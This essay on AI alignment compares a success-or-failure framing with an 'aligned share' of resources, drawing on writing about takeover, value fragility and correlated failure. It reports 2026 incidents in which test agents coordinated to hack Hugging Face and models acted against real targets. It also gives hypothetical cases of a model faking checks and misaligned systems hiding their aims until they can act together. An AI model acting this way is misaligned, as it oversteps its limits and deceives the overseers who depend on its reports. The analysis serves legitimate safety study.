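# Alignment outcomes as a share of resources or as success or failure

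## What is the difference between asking whether alignment succeeds and asking how much is aligned?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. A spam filter with the wrong aim is a nuisance, but if a system that can run companies or armies has the wrong aim, humanity could lose control over its own affairs. Some people who think about this risk ask whether anyone will solve the problem before very powerful systems arrive. Others ask what fraction of the world's resources will end up serving human aims.

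An imagined world shows how the two questions differ. Aligned systems use 70% of its AI compute (chips and machine time), and misaligned systems use the other 30%. The aligned systems write software, plan hospital rotas and advise governments. The misaligned ones also do useful work, but they hold money through human go-betweens and pursue aims that nobody gave them.

Suppose that 70% of a world's AI compute is aligned. One observer could say that alignment was solved, since engineers know how to build an aligned system and most of the systems in use are aligned. Another could say that it wasn't, since nearly a third of the most capable labour on the planet works toward ends that no human chose. They agree on the facts but differ over what "solved" means. If asked how much is aligned, both would answer 70% of AI compute.

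The *aligned share* is the fraction of a particular resource that aligned systems and the humans they serve steer at a particular time. It can differ widely between resources. Suppose AI systems do half of the world's productive work, with aligned systems doing 70% of that half, and people direct the other half themselves. Aligned systems and people together then steer 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 85% of production. Their share of military force at the same time could be well under half if the misaligned systems run most of the automated weapons.

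### The basic terms

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls a system *aligned* with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In his example, a system buys apples for someone it believes likes apples, but the person prefers oranges. The system is still aligned, because the definition concerns its motive, not its knowledge or skill. An aligned system can even build a misaligned one by mistake. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a misaligned system that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish. He admits that his definition is very imprecise. Nobody has settled what "trying" means for a machine, or what exactly a person "wants", and anyone who counts aligned systems faces both problems.

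The *principal*, which Christiano calls the operator, is the person or group a system acts for. The principal of a hospital's scheduling program is the hospital's management. The definition does not require a principal to be good. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a doomsday cult that builds an AI to destroy the world. The AI does what the cult intended, so Carlsmith does not count it as having "gone rogue". It is aligned with the cult under Christiano's definition.

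*Resources* are anything that gives its holder the means to make things happen, such as money, land, energy, weapons or data centres. Christiano uses *flexible influence* to mean resources or power whose use the holder can decide later. This includes bank savings but not a finished bridge.

To *steer* is to push events toward a particular outcome. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the example of the chess program Stockfish, which reaches checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. Two agents can be equally good at steering but pursue different outcomes, as equally able generals do on opposite sides of a war. Steering also differs from ownership. If a company owns a data centre and the system running there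 secretly spends half the machine time on its own project, the company steers only half of what it owns.

A *takeover* happens when AI systems that do not share human aims come to govern the world. For example, systems that already run the armies and police forces might stop obeying orders when nobody can take the job back from them. Carlsmith prefers the phrase "loss of control", because "takeover" suggests a single plan. In his messier version, many AI systems go rogue for unrelated reasons and end up with all the power, even though they continue to fight and trade with each other. He compares this with the way humans came to dominate the planet without any one group organising it.

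In a *multipolar world*, several AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates. An example would be a world where three governments and five companies each have their own AI systems and can each hold off the rest. Such a world can be good or bad for people. In Carlsmith's case of rogue systems in conflict with one another, the world is multipolar but humans no longer hold power.

### Success or failure

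People who use the *success-or-failure framing* hold that two facts about the first very powerful systems decide the outcome: what those systems are trying to bring about, and whether people can still correct them. If these facts are favorable, humanity keeps its future and has powerful help. Otherwise, the systems remove every later chance to fix them. In this view, outcomes in between are rare or do not last.

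The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to establish this way of speaking. The Oxford Martin School (2014) introduced the book with his comparison of humans to animals: the fate of many species now depends more on humans than on the species themselves, and the fate of humans would come to depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. Humans get to make the first move, but according to Reason's review of the book, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, they may get only one, since a running system would resist changes to its final goals.

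In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls the same situation the "first critical try". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities in every domain.) His bar for success is lower than many readers expect. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and he would accept a system that completes one enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks practically all of the difficulty is in getting the risk below near-certain extinction, and that a project able to do that could probably get it under 5% with slightly more effort.

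Someone who thinks this way can accept the 70% figure for the imagined world, but would see the contest as unfinished and expect one side to soon gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all others. People outside MIRI also commonly talk of a threshold. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who expects trouble particularly when systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they could then do so many more things.

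The meaning of "solved" is still unclear, even among people who like the word. In his earlier notes for *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith recalls that Bostrom and Yudkowsky left him picturing AI systems that people would happily give almost any amount of power. He now thinks that is the wrong standard, and he compares his own, more modest one with several stricter ones. Whether the 70/30 world counts as solved depends on which standard is used.

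| Standard for "solved" | Described by | What it requires | The 70/30 world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any survivors | MIRI | The first very powerful systems do not kill everyone | Met so far |
| Solving | Carlsmith | No takeover yet, and someone can safely get the main benefits of superintelligent AI agents | Met, if the aligned systems include such agents |
| Near-term safety | Carlsmith | No takeover for roughly the first few decades of superintelligence | Unknown |
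| Fully competitive safety | Carlsmith | Careful developers can keep pace with extremely careless ones, up to the most powerful AI possible | Unknown |
| Complete alignment | Carlsmith | AI systems fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection | The 70% figure leaves this open |

Carlsmith accepts the odd consequence that one actor can solve the problem, in his sense, and still be too late to prevent a takeover, for instance because that actor holds "too small a share of overall power" compared with less cautious rivals. Whether someone has solved alignment is therefore a separate question from how much is aligned.

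The essay *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* makes a more basic objection, that the verb "solve" is misleading. On this view, alignment is like a good marriage, which is never solved because the couple keep renegotiating it as both of them change. A defender of the success-or-failure framing would answer that a marriage allows second attempts, while alignment may not.

### A share

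People who use the *share framing* start from the fact that influence over the future is already divided among states, firms, families and individuals. Powerful AI adds new holders of influence and may greatly change how it is divided. The result can be better or worse by any amount, so they describe it with a number.

The researcher Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, gave this idea a mathematical form. Each of *n* players picks an action, and player *i* then receives a share *s*ᵢ of some fixed total. No share is negative, and together they make up the whole:

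*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = 1

A coalition's share is the sum of its members' shares. Taylor was thinking of the players as powerful AI systems and the total as the universe's resources, and she called one of her results good news for anyone who expects a large majority of those systems to be aligned with human values. Christiano took up her argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) and stated the premise it depends on, which is that a similarly sized group of humans can also do whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain long-run influence.

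Since nobody knows which division will come about, people who speak of shares often use the *expected share*, which is the average of the aligned share across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance to a lasting 70/30 world, a 30% chance to a world where aligned systems and their principals steer everything, and a 20% chance to a complete takeover, her expected share is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

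A second forecaster might put 65% on complete success, 35% on complete failure and nothing in between. His expected share is also 0.65, which in his case is just the probability of success, so he can talk in terms of shares without changing any of his beliefs. Although the two forecasters have the same expected share, they disagree about how likely partial success is and whether a division like 70/30 would last if the world reached it.

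### Three claims about degrees

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No", and add at once that partial alignment "is still likely to be catastrophic". This can look evasive from two people who, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) puts it, regard losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. But their answer is consistent, because "alignment comes in degrees" can mean three things:

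- One system can be more or less aligned.
- A larger or smaller part of the world's systems, weighted by the resources they steer, can be aligned.
- The final outcome can be more or less good.

Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a single company supplies the whole world with one model, and every copy does what its owner wants except that it hides its own errors. The model is partly aligned, but because all the copies are alike, the aligned share is either 0 or 1, depending on whether one counts such a model as aligned. If the hidden errors also determine whether people can ever correct the model, the outcome also has only two possible values.

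Every system in the 70/30 world could be either wholly loyal or wholly disloyal. The aligned share would still be a matter of degree, even though each system's alignment would be all or nothing. If one side later defeated the other and took everything, the outcome would be all or nothing too.

The outcome can also vary while the aligned share stays the same. If one wholly misaligned superintelligent system controls everything, the aligned share is zero, but the system might kill everyone or might leave people the Earth for reasons of its own. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that leaving people the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the system's resources, and perhaps a trillionth if it kept people only as computer emulations of their minds. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats a roughly similar future as likely, with humans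 who live well but never hold more than a tiny part of all resources. That future is a success by the standard of "any survivors", but Yudkowsky and Soares call the ruin of all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe "a cosmic-scale tragedy".

Much of the confusion comes from treating these claims as interchangeable. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that acting nicely 95% of the time does not make a system 95% nice, and that nobody should expect such a system to hand over a respectable portion of resources later. They also imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, though they do not consider this a plausible forecast. It gives people the same "best" day over and over forever. By a count of human values, the system is almost completely aligned, but the future it makes has lost most of its worth.

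A high aligned share doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In a talk about the period after people have solved technical alignment, Carlsmith worries that good values may lose out to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. This could happen even if every system served its principal faithfully. The aligned share would then be 100%, but the principals who cared least about anything except expansion could still end up controlling the future.

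In practice, measuring the share also depends on judgments about single systems. To report that 70% of compute is aligned, someone has to classify each system as aligned or not. If every system is either wholly loyal or wholly disloyal, they only have to find out which it is. But if a system obeys its owner and hides its errors, they also have to choose a rule for classifying it, and a stricter rule could lower the share from 70% to 40% even if every system behaved the same as before.

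## Can one AI system be partly aligned, and how would it count?

A system can do what its owner wants most of the time and work against the owner the rest of the time. How much such a system adds to the aligned share depends on whether one counts models, running copies, tasks or resources.

### Four units

Suppose an insurer runs 1,000 copies of one AI model to settle 100,000 claims worth $100 million in total. The largest 5,000 claims (5%) are worth $40 million and need long checks. The model skips those checks and records them as done. It can tell that the insurer wants them, so this is not the kind of honest mistake that Christiano's definition allows.

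| Unit | What the insurer counts | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One model, which fakes some checks | 0%, or 100% under a rule that tolerates faking on 5% of claims |
| Running copy | Copies that never fake a check, out of 1,000 | 95% if 50 copies handle all the large claims, 0% if every copy gets five of them |
| Task | 95,000 honest settlements out of 100,000 | 95% |
| Money | $60 million honestly settled out of $100 million | 60% |

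With only one model, the answer again depends on the rule for classifying it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses a very strict rule, under which an AI is misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. By that rule, the insurer's model could be misaligned even if it never faked a check, because its training might have left out something people care about.

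Counting copies has a different weakness. The insurer could raise the figure from 0% to 95% by sending all the large claims to the same 50 copies, without changing any settlement. It's also unclear whether copies of a model are one AI or many. Carlsmith thinks this matters less than how easily the copies can coordinate and whether they have similar ultimate goals.

Counting tasks avoids the routing problem. The research group EleutherAI also defines uncooperative behaviour per task in its 2026 model of AI development. But some tasks are hard to classify. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a lab's written rules imply that its AI should lie when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it. The people who wrote the rules never thought of this case, so it's hard to say whether they intended the lie.

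Money comes closest to measuring the aligned share, since it is a resource. But the 60% depends on why the model was honest about the small claims, and the insurer's records would look the same whatever the reason. Perhaps the model does care about the insurer's wishes and skips checks only when they are long. Or perhaps its only goal was to clear the queue, and short checks took so little time that it had no reason to skip them. In that case a misaligned system handled all $100 million, and the aligned share is zero.

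### What investigators counted in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a running copy of a model working through a task in many steps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives detailed counts. Two of the investigators were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was from Redwood Research.

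OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of these joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

The 700 attackers were 58% of the 1,200 agents on the board, and at most 3.5% of all the agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, METR found that over 90% joined in. So most of the 500 agents that didn't join were probably not active on the board when the attack took off, and the 500 shouldn't all be counted as refusals. METR does describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

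Copies of one model can therefore behave very differently, but much of the difference here came from their circumstances. OpenAI had accidentally given impossible tasks to most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat. Agents that had solvable tasks, or never found the board, showed little about what they would have done there.

Conduct also varied within a single copy. One agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it. The agent that vetoed it seems to have been a leading contributor to the attack. A count of copies includes that agent simply as an attacker, although it held back on one task while breaking the rules on others.

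The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
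|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

The overall rate of 8% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If it had tested only Mythos 5 and seen the same behaviour, the rate would have been 21%. The rate also depends on the test conditions, as the testers deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear to the agent to be impossible within the rules, but in others an agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

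Even a perfect measurement of that rate would not be a share of the world's resources. To get from one to the other, let *r*ᵢ be the fraction of a resource that tasks of kind *i* control, and let *m*ᵢ be the part of that fraction on which AI systems act against their principals. The misdirected share is then

*r*₁*m*₁ + *r*₂*m*₂ + *r*₃*m*₃ + …

For the insurer, large claims have *r* = 0.4 and *m* = 1, while small claims have *r* = 0.6 and *m* = 0, so the misdirected share is 0.4. A hacking test gives a rough idea of *m* for one unusual kind of task that controls almost none of the world's money or compute. Calculating the misdirected share for the whole world would require both *r* and *m* for every important kind of work. Systems might misbehave less in ordinary work than in a hard test with the filters off, but ordinary work can also give them access to far more money.

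### Could almost aligned be worth nothing?

These ways of counting all assume that the aligned part of a system's behaviour is worth something. Many people who use the success-or-failure framing doubt this, at least for very powerful systems. Their argument is often called value fragility, after Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*.

In Carlsmith's reconstruction, the argument starts from a superintelligent system with long-term goals. People cannot contain it by limiting its options, and inner rules such as "don't lie" do not limit how hard it pursues those goals. It won't let anyone correct it or switch it off. It therefore pushes the world as far as it can toward whatever it values, and if its goals are even slightly wrong, the extreme version of them contains almost nothing that people care about. The earlier example of a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for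 novelty illustrates the kind of result proponents have in mind.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a related result in a mathematical model. It has four parts:

- A person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The person's utility *U* rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A state *s* of the world is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute, so at some point more of one thing means less of another.
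- A robot receives a *proxy*, a goal that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*. It pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. This is because the robot can lower any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

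One example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the proxy that the system optimizes includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue starts at 1, engagement at 3, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, and that nothing can fall below zero. Utility is 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement, it might pass through a state where all four attributes equal 5. Utility is then 20, the highest possible. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility there is only 14.1, so the system, after first helping its designers, leaves them worse off than they were at the start.

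Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that the loss can be far worse. It assumes that for every level of utility *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* is *compact*. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any *u*, however low, full optimisation leaves the person at *u* or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

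Under some technical assumptions, the compactness condition holds, for instance, when each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute brings a smaller gain than the last, with the gains shrinking toward zero. It can fail if people value the millionth hour of entertainment as much as the first and supplying it takes no more resources, because more entertainment could then make up for any loss elsewhere.

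The theorem does not depend on how many attributes the proxy leaves out. A proxy that includes 99 of 100 attributes can lead to the same ruin as a proxy that includes one, which supports the claim that "99% aligned" can be a meaningless description of a system's goals. However, the size of the loss depends heavily on how far the omitted attribute can fall. In the example with a floor at zero, the designers lose about an eighth of what they started with, which is bad but not catastrophic. The theorem also does not obviously apply to the insurer's model, since a system that fakes 5% of its checks need not be pushing any goal to the limit.

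### Limits, correction and trade

The same paper describes two solutions. The first is to limit the robot's side effects. If the robot must leave unchanged every attribute the proxy omits, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain for the person. This is difficult because it requires protecting a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

The other solution is to keep correcting the robot. The person inspects the world at regular intervals, then gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the robot could do enormous damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first inspection. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot wastes no resources. Each step is then an improvement, until too many attributes matter equally, if the proxy always contains the attributes that currently matter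 most to the person for the resources they use and the robot changes the world slowly enough between inspections. The person must also stay able to change the proxy. Combining correction with the limit on side effects leads to the best possible state.

The dispute is therefore largely about whether people could still correct a superintelligent system. If they could, an incomplete goal would be a fault they could repair. Carlsmith does not assume that people will lose this ability, and he thinks that rules such as "don't lie" and limits on a system's options can probably help. He finds the extreme version of value fragility counterintuitive and is unsure what a more moderate version should look like.

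Another reply is that AI systems don't have to share all human values for people to do well. An employee rarely wants exactly what the employer wants, but does the job for a wage. Similarly, a company could hire an AI that cares only about paperclips. The AI would do the company's accounts and spend its pay on paperclips, and both would gain. If the AI could own property and rely on the courts, it might have little reason to risk stealing.

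This works as long as the AI gains more from trade than from theft. People who believe in value fragility expect that a system far more capable than humans would not need to trade with them, and that no court could restrain it. If they are right, wages will secure good behaviour only until the system is strong enough to take what it wants. Trade also complicates the count, because a copy that keeps the company's accounts for a wage steers some resources for the company and some for its own ends.

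### Partial losses of control

Carlsmith notes that rogue AI systems might end up with only a fraction of civilisation. He treats this as a smaller version of a full "loss of control", in which only that fraction is lost. This lets him keep a yes-or-no definition of failure and still describe outcomes as shares.

Carlsmith also separates power that AI systems seize from power that people give them. A company might make an AI its chief executive, or a city might use robots as police. People might also grant AI systems property and political rights because they think the systems' interests matter morally. He does not count such transfers as a loss of control, even if the AIs end up with most of the world's resources, as long as nobody was manipulated or coerced and the systems never seek power in ways their users and designers did not intend. He accepts that the result could still be bad.

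The aligned share and the rogue share don't have to add up to 100%. For example, people and the systems that serve them might steer 70% of the world's wealth, while rogue systems steer 10% and law-abiding AI citizens own the remaining 20% and spend it as they like. The aligned share is then 70% and the rogue share is 10%. The AI citizens' 20% belongs to neither, because they obey the law but don't act for a principal.

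These figures can change even if no money or weapons are transferred. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a dictator puts an AI general in charge of the army. While the general follows orders, even an invasion need not be rogue behaviour, since the dictator may have intended it. If the dictator asks for the army back and the general refuses, the army then counts towards the rogue share, although the general already commanded it.

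## Why might the outcome still be all or nothing?

A division like 70% aligned and 30% misaligned may never occur, even if each system's alignment is a matter of degree. One developer could pull so far ahead that its system's aims determine the whole outcome. Or the developers could stay level but build systems so similar that either all are aligned or none are.

### When does a lead become decisive?

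*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, sets out his argument that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough for complete world domination. In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. Rivals have time to catch up if the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence (the "takeoff") takes decades, but if it takes a week, the leader can finish before anyone else has started. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting between minutes and years was more likely than one lasting decades.

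The size of the advantage depends on the length of the lead and the speed of progress. Let capability mean how much a project can produce with a given budget. If capability doubles every *d* months and the rival follows the same path *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

With a three-month lead, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, 8 times if it doubles every month and roughly 8,000 times if it doubles every week.

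Christiano doubted that progress would be fast enough. In a reply published with the guide, he pointed out that new technologies usually spread, because their owners gain more by selling or leasing them widely than by keeping them to themselves. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. To gain a 10,000-fold advantage within a three-month lead, the team would have to double its productivity about once a week. Christiano considered a jump that large conceivable but unlikely.

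His threshold falls as budgets grow. A 10,000-fold gain on a billion dollars is worth $10 trillion of ordinary spending. A project with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold advantage to reach the same total. A doubling every two weeks is enough for that.

A commenter on the guide objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world, because dominating one well-chosen part of it, such as the armed forces, might be enough. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which also takes soldiers and equipment, and that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's. But confiscation may only move the lead from a company to a government. Bostrom expected that states that saw a takeoff coming would want to monitor or take control of the leading projects. *The free world must prevail*, an essay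 about AI and national power in *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons.

Christiano thought a sudden change in which resources are valuable was a more realistic route to an all-or-nothing outcome. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could go to 90% if AI research capacity abruptly became worth more than everything else. He still thought this was not very likely, because people who saw the change coming would invest in that capacity beforehand.

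An advantage also leads to an all-or-nothing outcome only if its holder uses it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for several years after 1945 and did not try to rule the world with them, though it's doubtful that it had enough bombs to succeed. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to form a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency that can solve all major global coordination problems.

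### Would AI research widen a small lead?

Christiano's objection is strongest if AI improves gradually. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues from historical cases that one project could gain a decisive advantage even then. For example, the leader could use its best systems for its own research, sell only older ones, and keep learning from whatever its rivals publish.

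If an AI developer is three months ahead of its rival when its systems become good enough to make its research ten times as fast, it will do 30 months' worth of research at the old pace before the rival reaches the same point. The rival then gets the same speed-up and stays three months behind, but three months now contain ten times as much progress. The gap in capability can therefore grow even though the lag in time stays the same. Evidence that competitors are only a few months apart counts against a decisive advantage if the pace of research stays the same, but it counts much less if the pace is about to change.

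The example simply assumes the tenfold speed-up. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* finds the same fault in Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff, calling them circular because each is plausible or relevant only if the takeoff, or some key part of it, is already fast.

The speed-up might also reach everyone at nearly the same time. Bostrom defines the "crossover" as the point after which a system's own work drives most of its improvement. As KatjaGrace notes, most of the improvement before that point comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. After the crossover, a leader that sells access to its system gives its customers part of the speed-up. If it refuses to sell, it gives up money that it could spend on chips and staff.

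A single project's chance of pulling far ahead depends largely on whether AI progress comes from a few large insights or thousands of small ones. KatjaGrace quotes Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher for nine years and never saw the choice among reasonable architectures (the overall design of a system) make a huge difference. If small improvements matter more, a project with a tiny part of the world's talent will struggle to out-invent everyone else. But Hanson did this work in the 1980s and 1990s, when no AI system could do the research itself, so his experience is weak evidence about a leader that uses copies of its best model as researchers. If compute matters more than ideas, keeping ideas secret helps the leader little, but the project with the most chips could still pull ahead for as long as its money lasts.

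### A lead over people

The dispute about rival developers does not affect the version of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which is about the advantage a superintelligent system would have over people, whoever built it. Such a system would have options its makers never thought of. For almost any goal it might have, people would be a nuisance, because they can interfere and they use resources. On this view, people would be no safer if two companies finished on the same day than if one finished a year ahead.

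Having many equally capable systems with different goals would not help either. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that they could cooperate well enough to act as one. They might keep a balance of power among themselves that excludes people.

The weak point in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is the claim that the systems would side with each other. Opposing lawyers understand each other better than their clients understand them, yet they seldom unite against their clients. But lawyers need clients and answer to courts, and the last section's discussion of trade left open whether superintelligent systems would be under any similar pressure. The argument also requires most or all of the systems to be misaligned. If half of them served people faithfully, people would have powerful allies, so the argument depends partly on whether different developers are likely to fail together.

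### Ten developers with the same odds

Suppose ten developers each control a tenth of the world's AI compute, and each has a 30% chance of building a misaligned system. The aligned share of AI compute is then the fraction of developers who build aligned systems.

If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. The aligned share will probably be close to 70%, since there is a 70% chance that six, seven or eight developers succeed. At the other extreme, if all ten use the same method and it works either for everyone or for no one, there is a 30% chance that they all fail.

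For the cases in between, let *c* be the probability that one common cause decides the result for all ten, and let each developer otherwise succeed or fail on its own. The number *c* is then also the correlation between any two developers' results, and the chance that all ten fail is

0.3*c* + 0.3¹⁰(1 − *c*)

| Correlation *c* | All ten fail | Some fail, some succeed | All ten succeed | Expected share |
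|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% | 97.2% | 2.8% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 48.6% | 36.4% | 70% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 70% |

The expected share is the same in every row, so it doesn't show how likely total failure is. Adding more developers doesn't lower that likelihood much. With a hundred developers and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all of them fail is still 15%.

Real correlation would probably come in clusters. Seven of the ten might build on one *base model*, a large general model that developers adapt to particular products, and the other three on another. If each base model has its own 30% chance of a flaw that makes everything built on it misaligned, there are four possible results:

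| Which base model is flawed | Probability | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9% | 0% |
| Only the one with seven developers | 21% | 30% |
| Only the one with three developers | 21% | 70% |
| Neither | 49% | 100% |

A decisive strategic advantage can produce an all-or-nothing result even if developers' failures are uncorrelated. If the ten developers fail independently and one of them, picked at random, ends up with everything, the aligned share again has a 30% chance of being 0 and a 70% chance of being 1. This assumes that misaligned systems are no better at winning than aligned ones. If seven systems are aligned and three are not, but each misaligned system is twice as likely to win as each aligned one because its developer skipped some slow safety work, the chance that an aligned system wins drops from 70% to 7/(7 + 6), or about 54%.

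### How similar will the systems be?

There are good economic reasons to expect AI systems to be similar. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one, so a developer that has trained a model can run many copies, and adapting it to a new job is much cheaper than training another. Most other organisations will rent the model because that is also cheaper than training their own. A government that doesn't trust foreign AI may train its own, but since a failed training run is so expensive, it will be tempted to copy a method that has already worked, and could copy a hidden flaw with it. More reckless developers may start training their own models once it gets cheap, but the best systems will probably be far ahead of theirs by then.

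This argument shows that developers will use similar algorithms, but not that their systems will be equally aligned. Developers also *fine-tune* their models, which means training them further on examples of a particular kind of work, and a model tuned to write advertisements may pick up different aims from one tuned to check contracts. One could reply that a sufficiently general model can already do both jobs, and that fine-tuning mostly indicates which one is wanted. The model would then have the same aim in both jobs, whether that aim is to do what it is asked or something else. This reply is more convincing for very general systems than for narrow ones, and it assumes that such a model has one settled aim that light training doesn't change.

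In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions far more often than the other six models, which is a little evidence that leading models from different companies behave differently. But these models could still share a deeper flaw. Some of the difference may also reflect skill, since a model can only attack an outside target it is able to reach.

Correlated failure can also reduce the warning people get. If ten developers fail independently, there is a 97% chance that some systems go wrong while others work, so engineers can compare them. If all the systems share a flaw, there is no working one to compare them with. Systems that deliberately hide their aims might also wait and act together when nobody can stop them. That would require coordination, which similarity doesn't guarantee, because even identical copies can compete for the same resources.

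Misaligned systems would also have to keep their aims secret until then, and a system can be misaligned without being good at hiding it. The attack on Hugging Face was a correlated failure, mostly by copies of one model, and investigators could still study it afterwards. But more capable systems might not give a similar warning.

This mechanism doesn't require superintelligence. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) describes a future in which millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities control large parts of the economy and the weapons. No single system would have a decisive advantage, but a flaw they all shared could still set the whole AI workforce against people.

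Cappelen and colleagues also apply the idea of correlation to humanity's protections, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese. The slices are scientific barriers to very powerful AI, a ban on building it, AI goals that leave people unharmed, and oversight that catches dangerous systems. Humanity survives if any one slice holds, so its chances depend on how reliable each slice is and whether the slices fail independently. The same reasoning applies inside one company. If a system has a 30% chance of bad goals and its monitor has an independent 30% chance of missing them, the chance of an undetected problem is 9%. If the monitor is a copy of the system and shares its goals, that chance could be close to 30%.

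### Close races

A close race makes a decisive lead less likely, but whatever keeps the race close can also make failures more correlated. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom gives the example of developers who publish their code and ideas. Everyone then has the same algorithms and differs mainly in compute and data, so leads shrink and more developers stay near the front. But they also reuse one another's code, so their systems may all contain the same flaw. Bostrom considers the net effect on the diversity of AI systems ambiguous, because openness adds developers but makes their designs more alike.

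Competition can also raise the chance of failure. In one of Bostrom's examples, a developer needs six more months to build and test its controls after the rest of the system works. If it has only a three-month lead, it must either go ahead without finishing them or fall three months behind a less careful rival. It faces a similar choice if the safe version runs a hundred times slower. More competitors make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. Situational Awareness likewise holds that every month of lead matters for safety.

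A single developer with a long lead might therefore offer a higher expected share, even though its success or failure would decide everything. If the extra time lets it cut its chance of failure from 30% to 15%, the expected share is 85%, compared with 70% for the ten developers in a race. Someone who cares most about avoiding total failure would still prefer the ten if their failures are independent, since the chance that they all fail is about 6 in a million, compared with 15% for the single developer. If the ten share a flaw and fail together, they have both the lower expected share and the higher chance of total failure.

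## If aligned systems hold 99% of resources, do they get 99% of the future?

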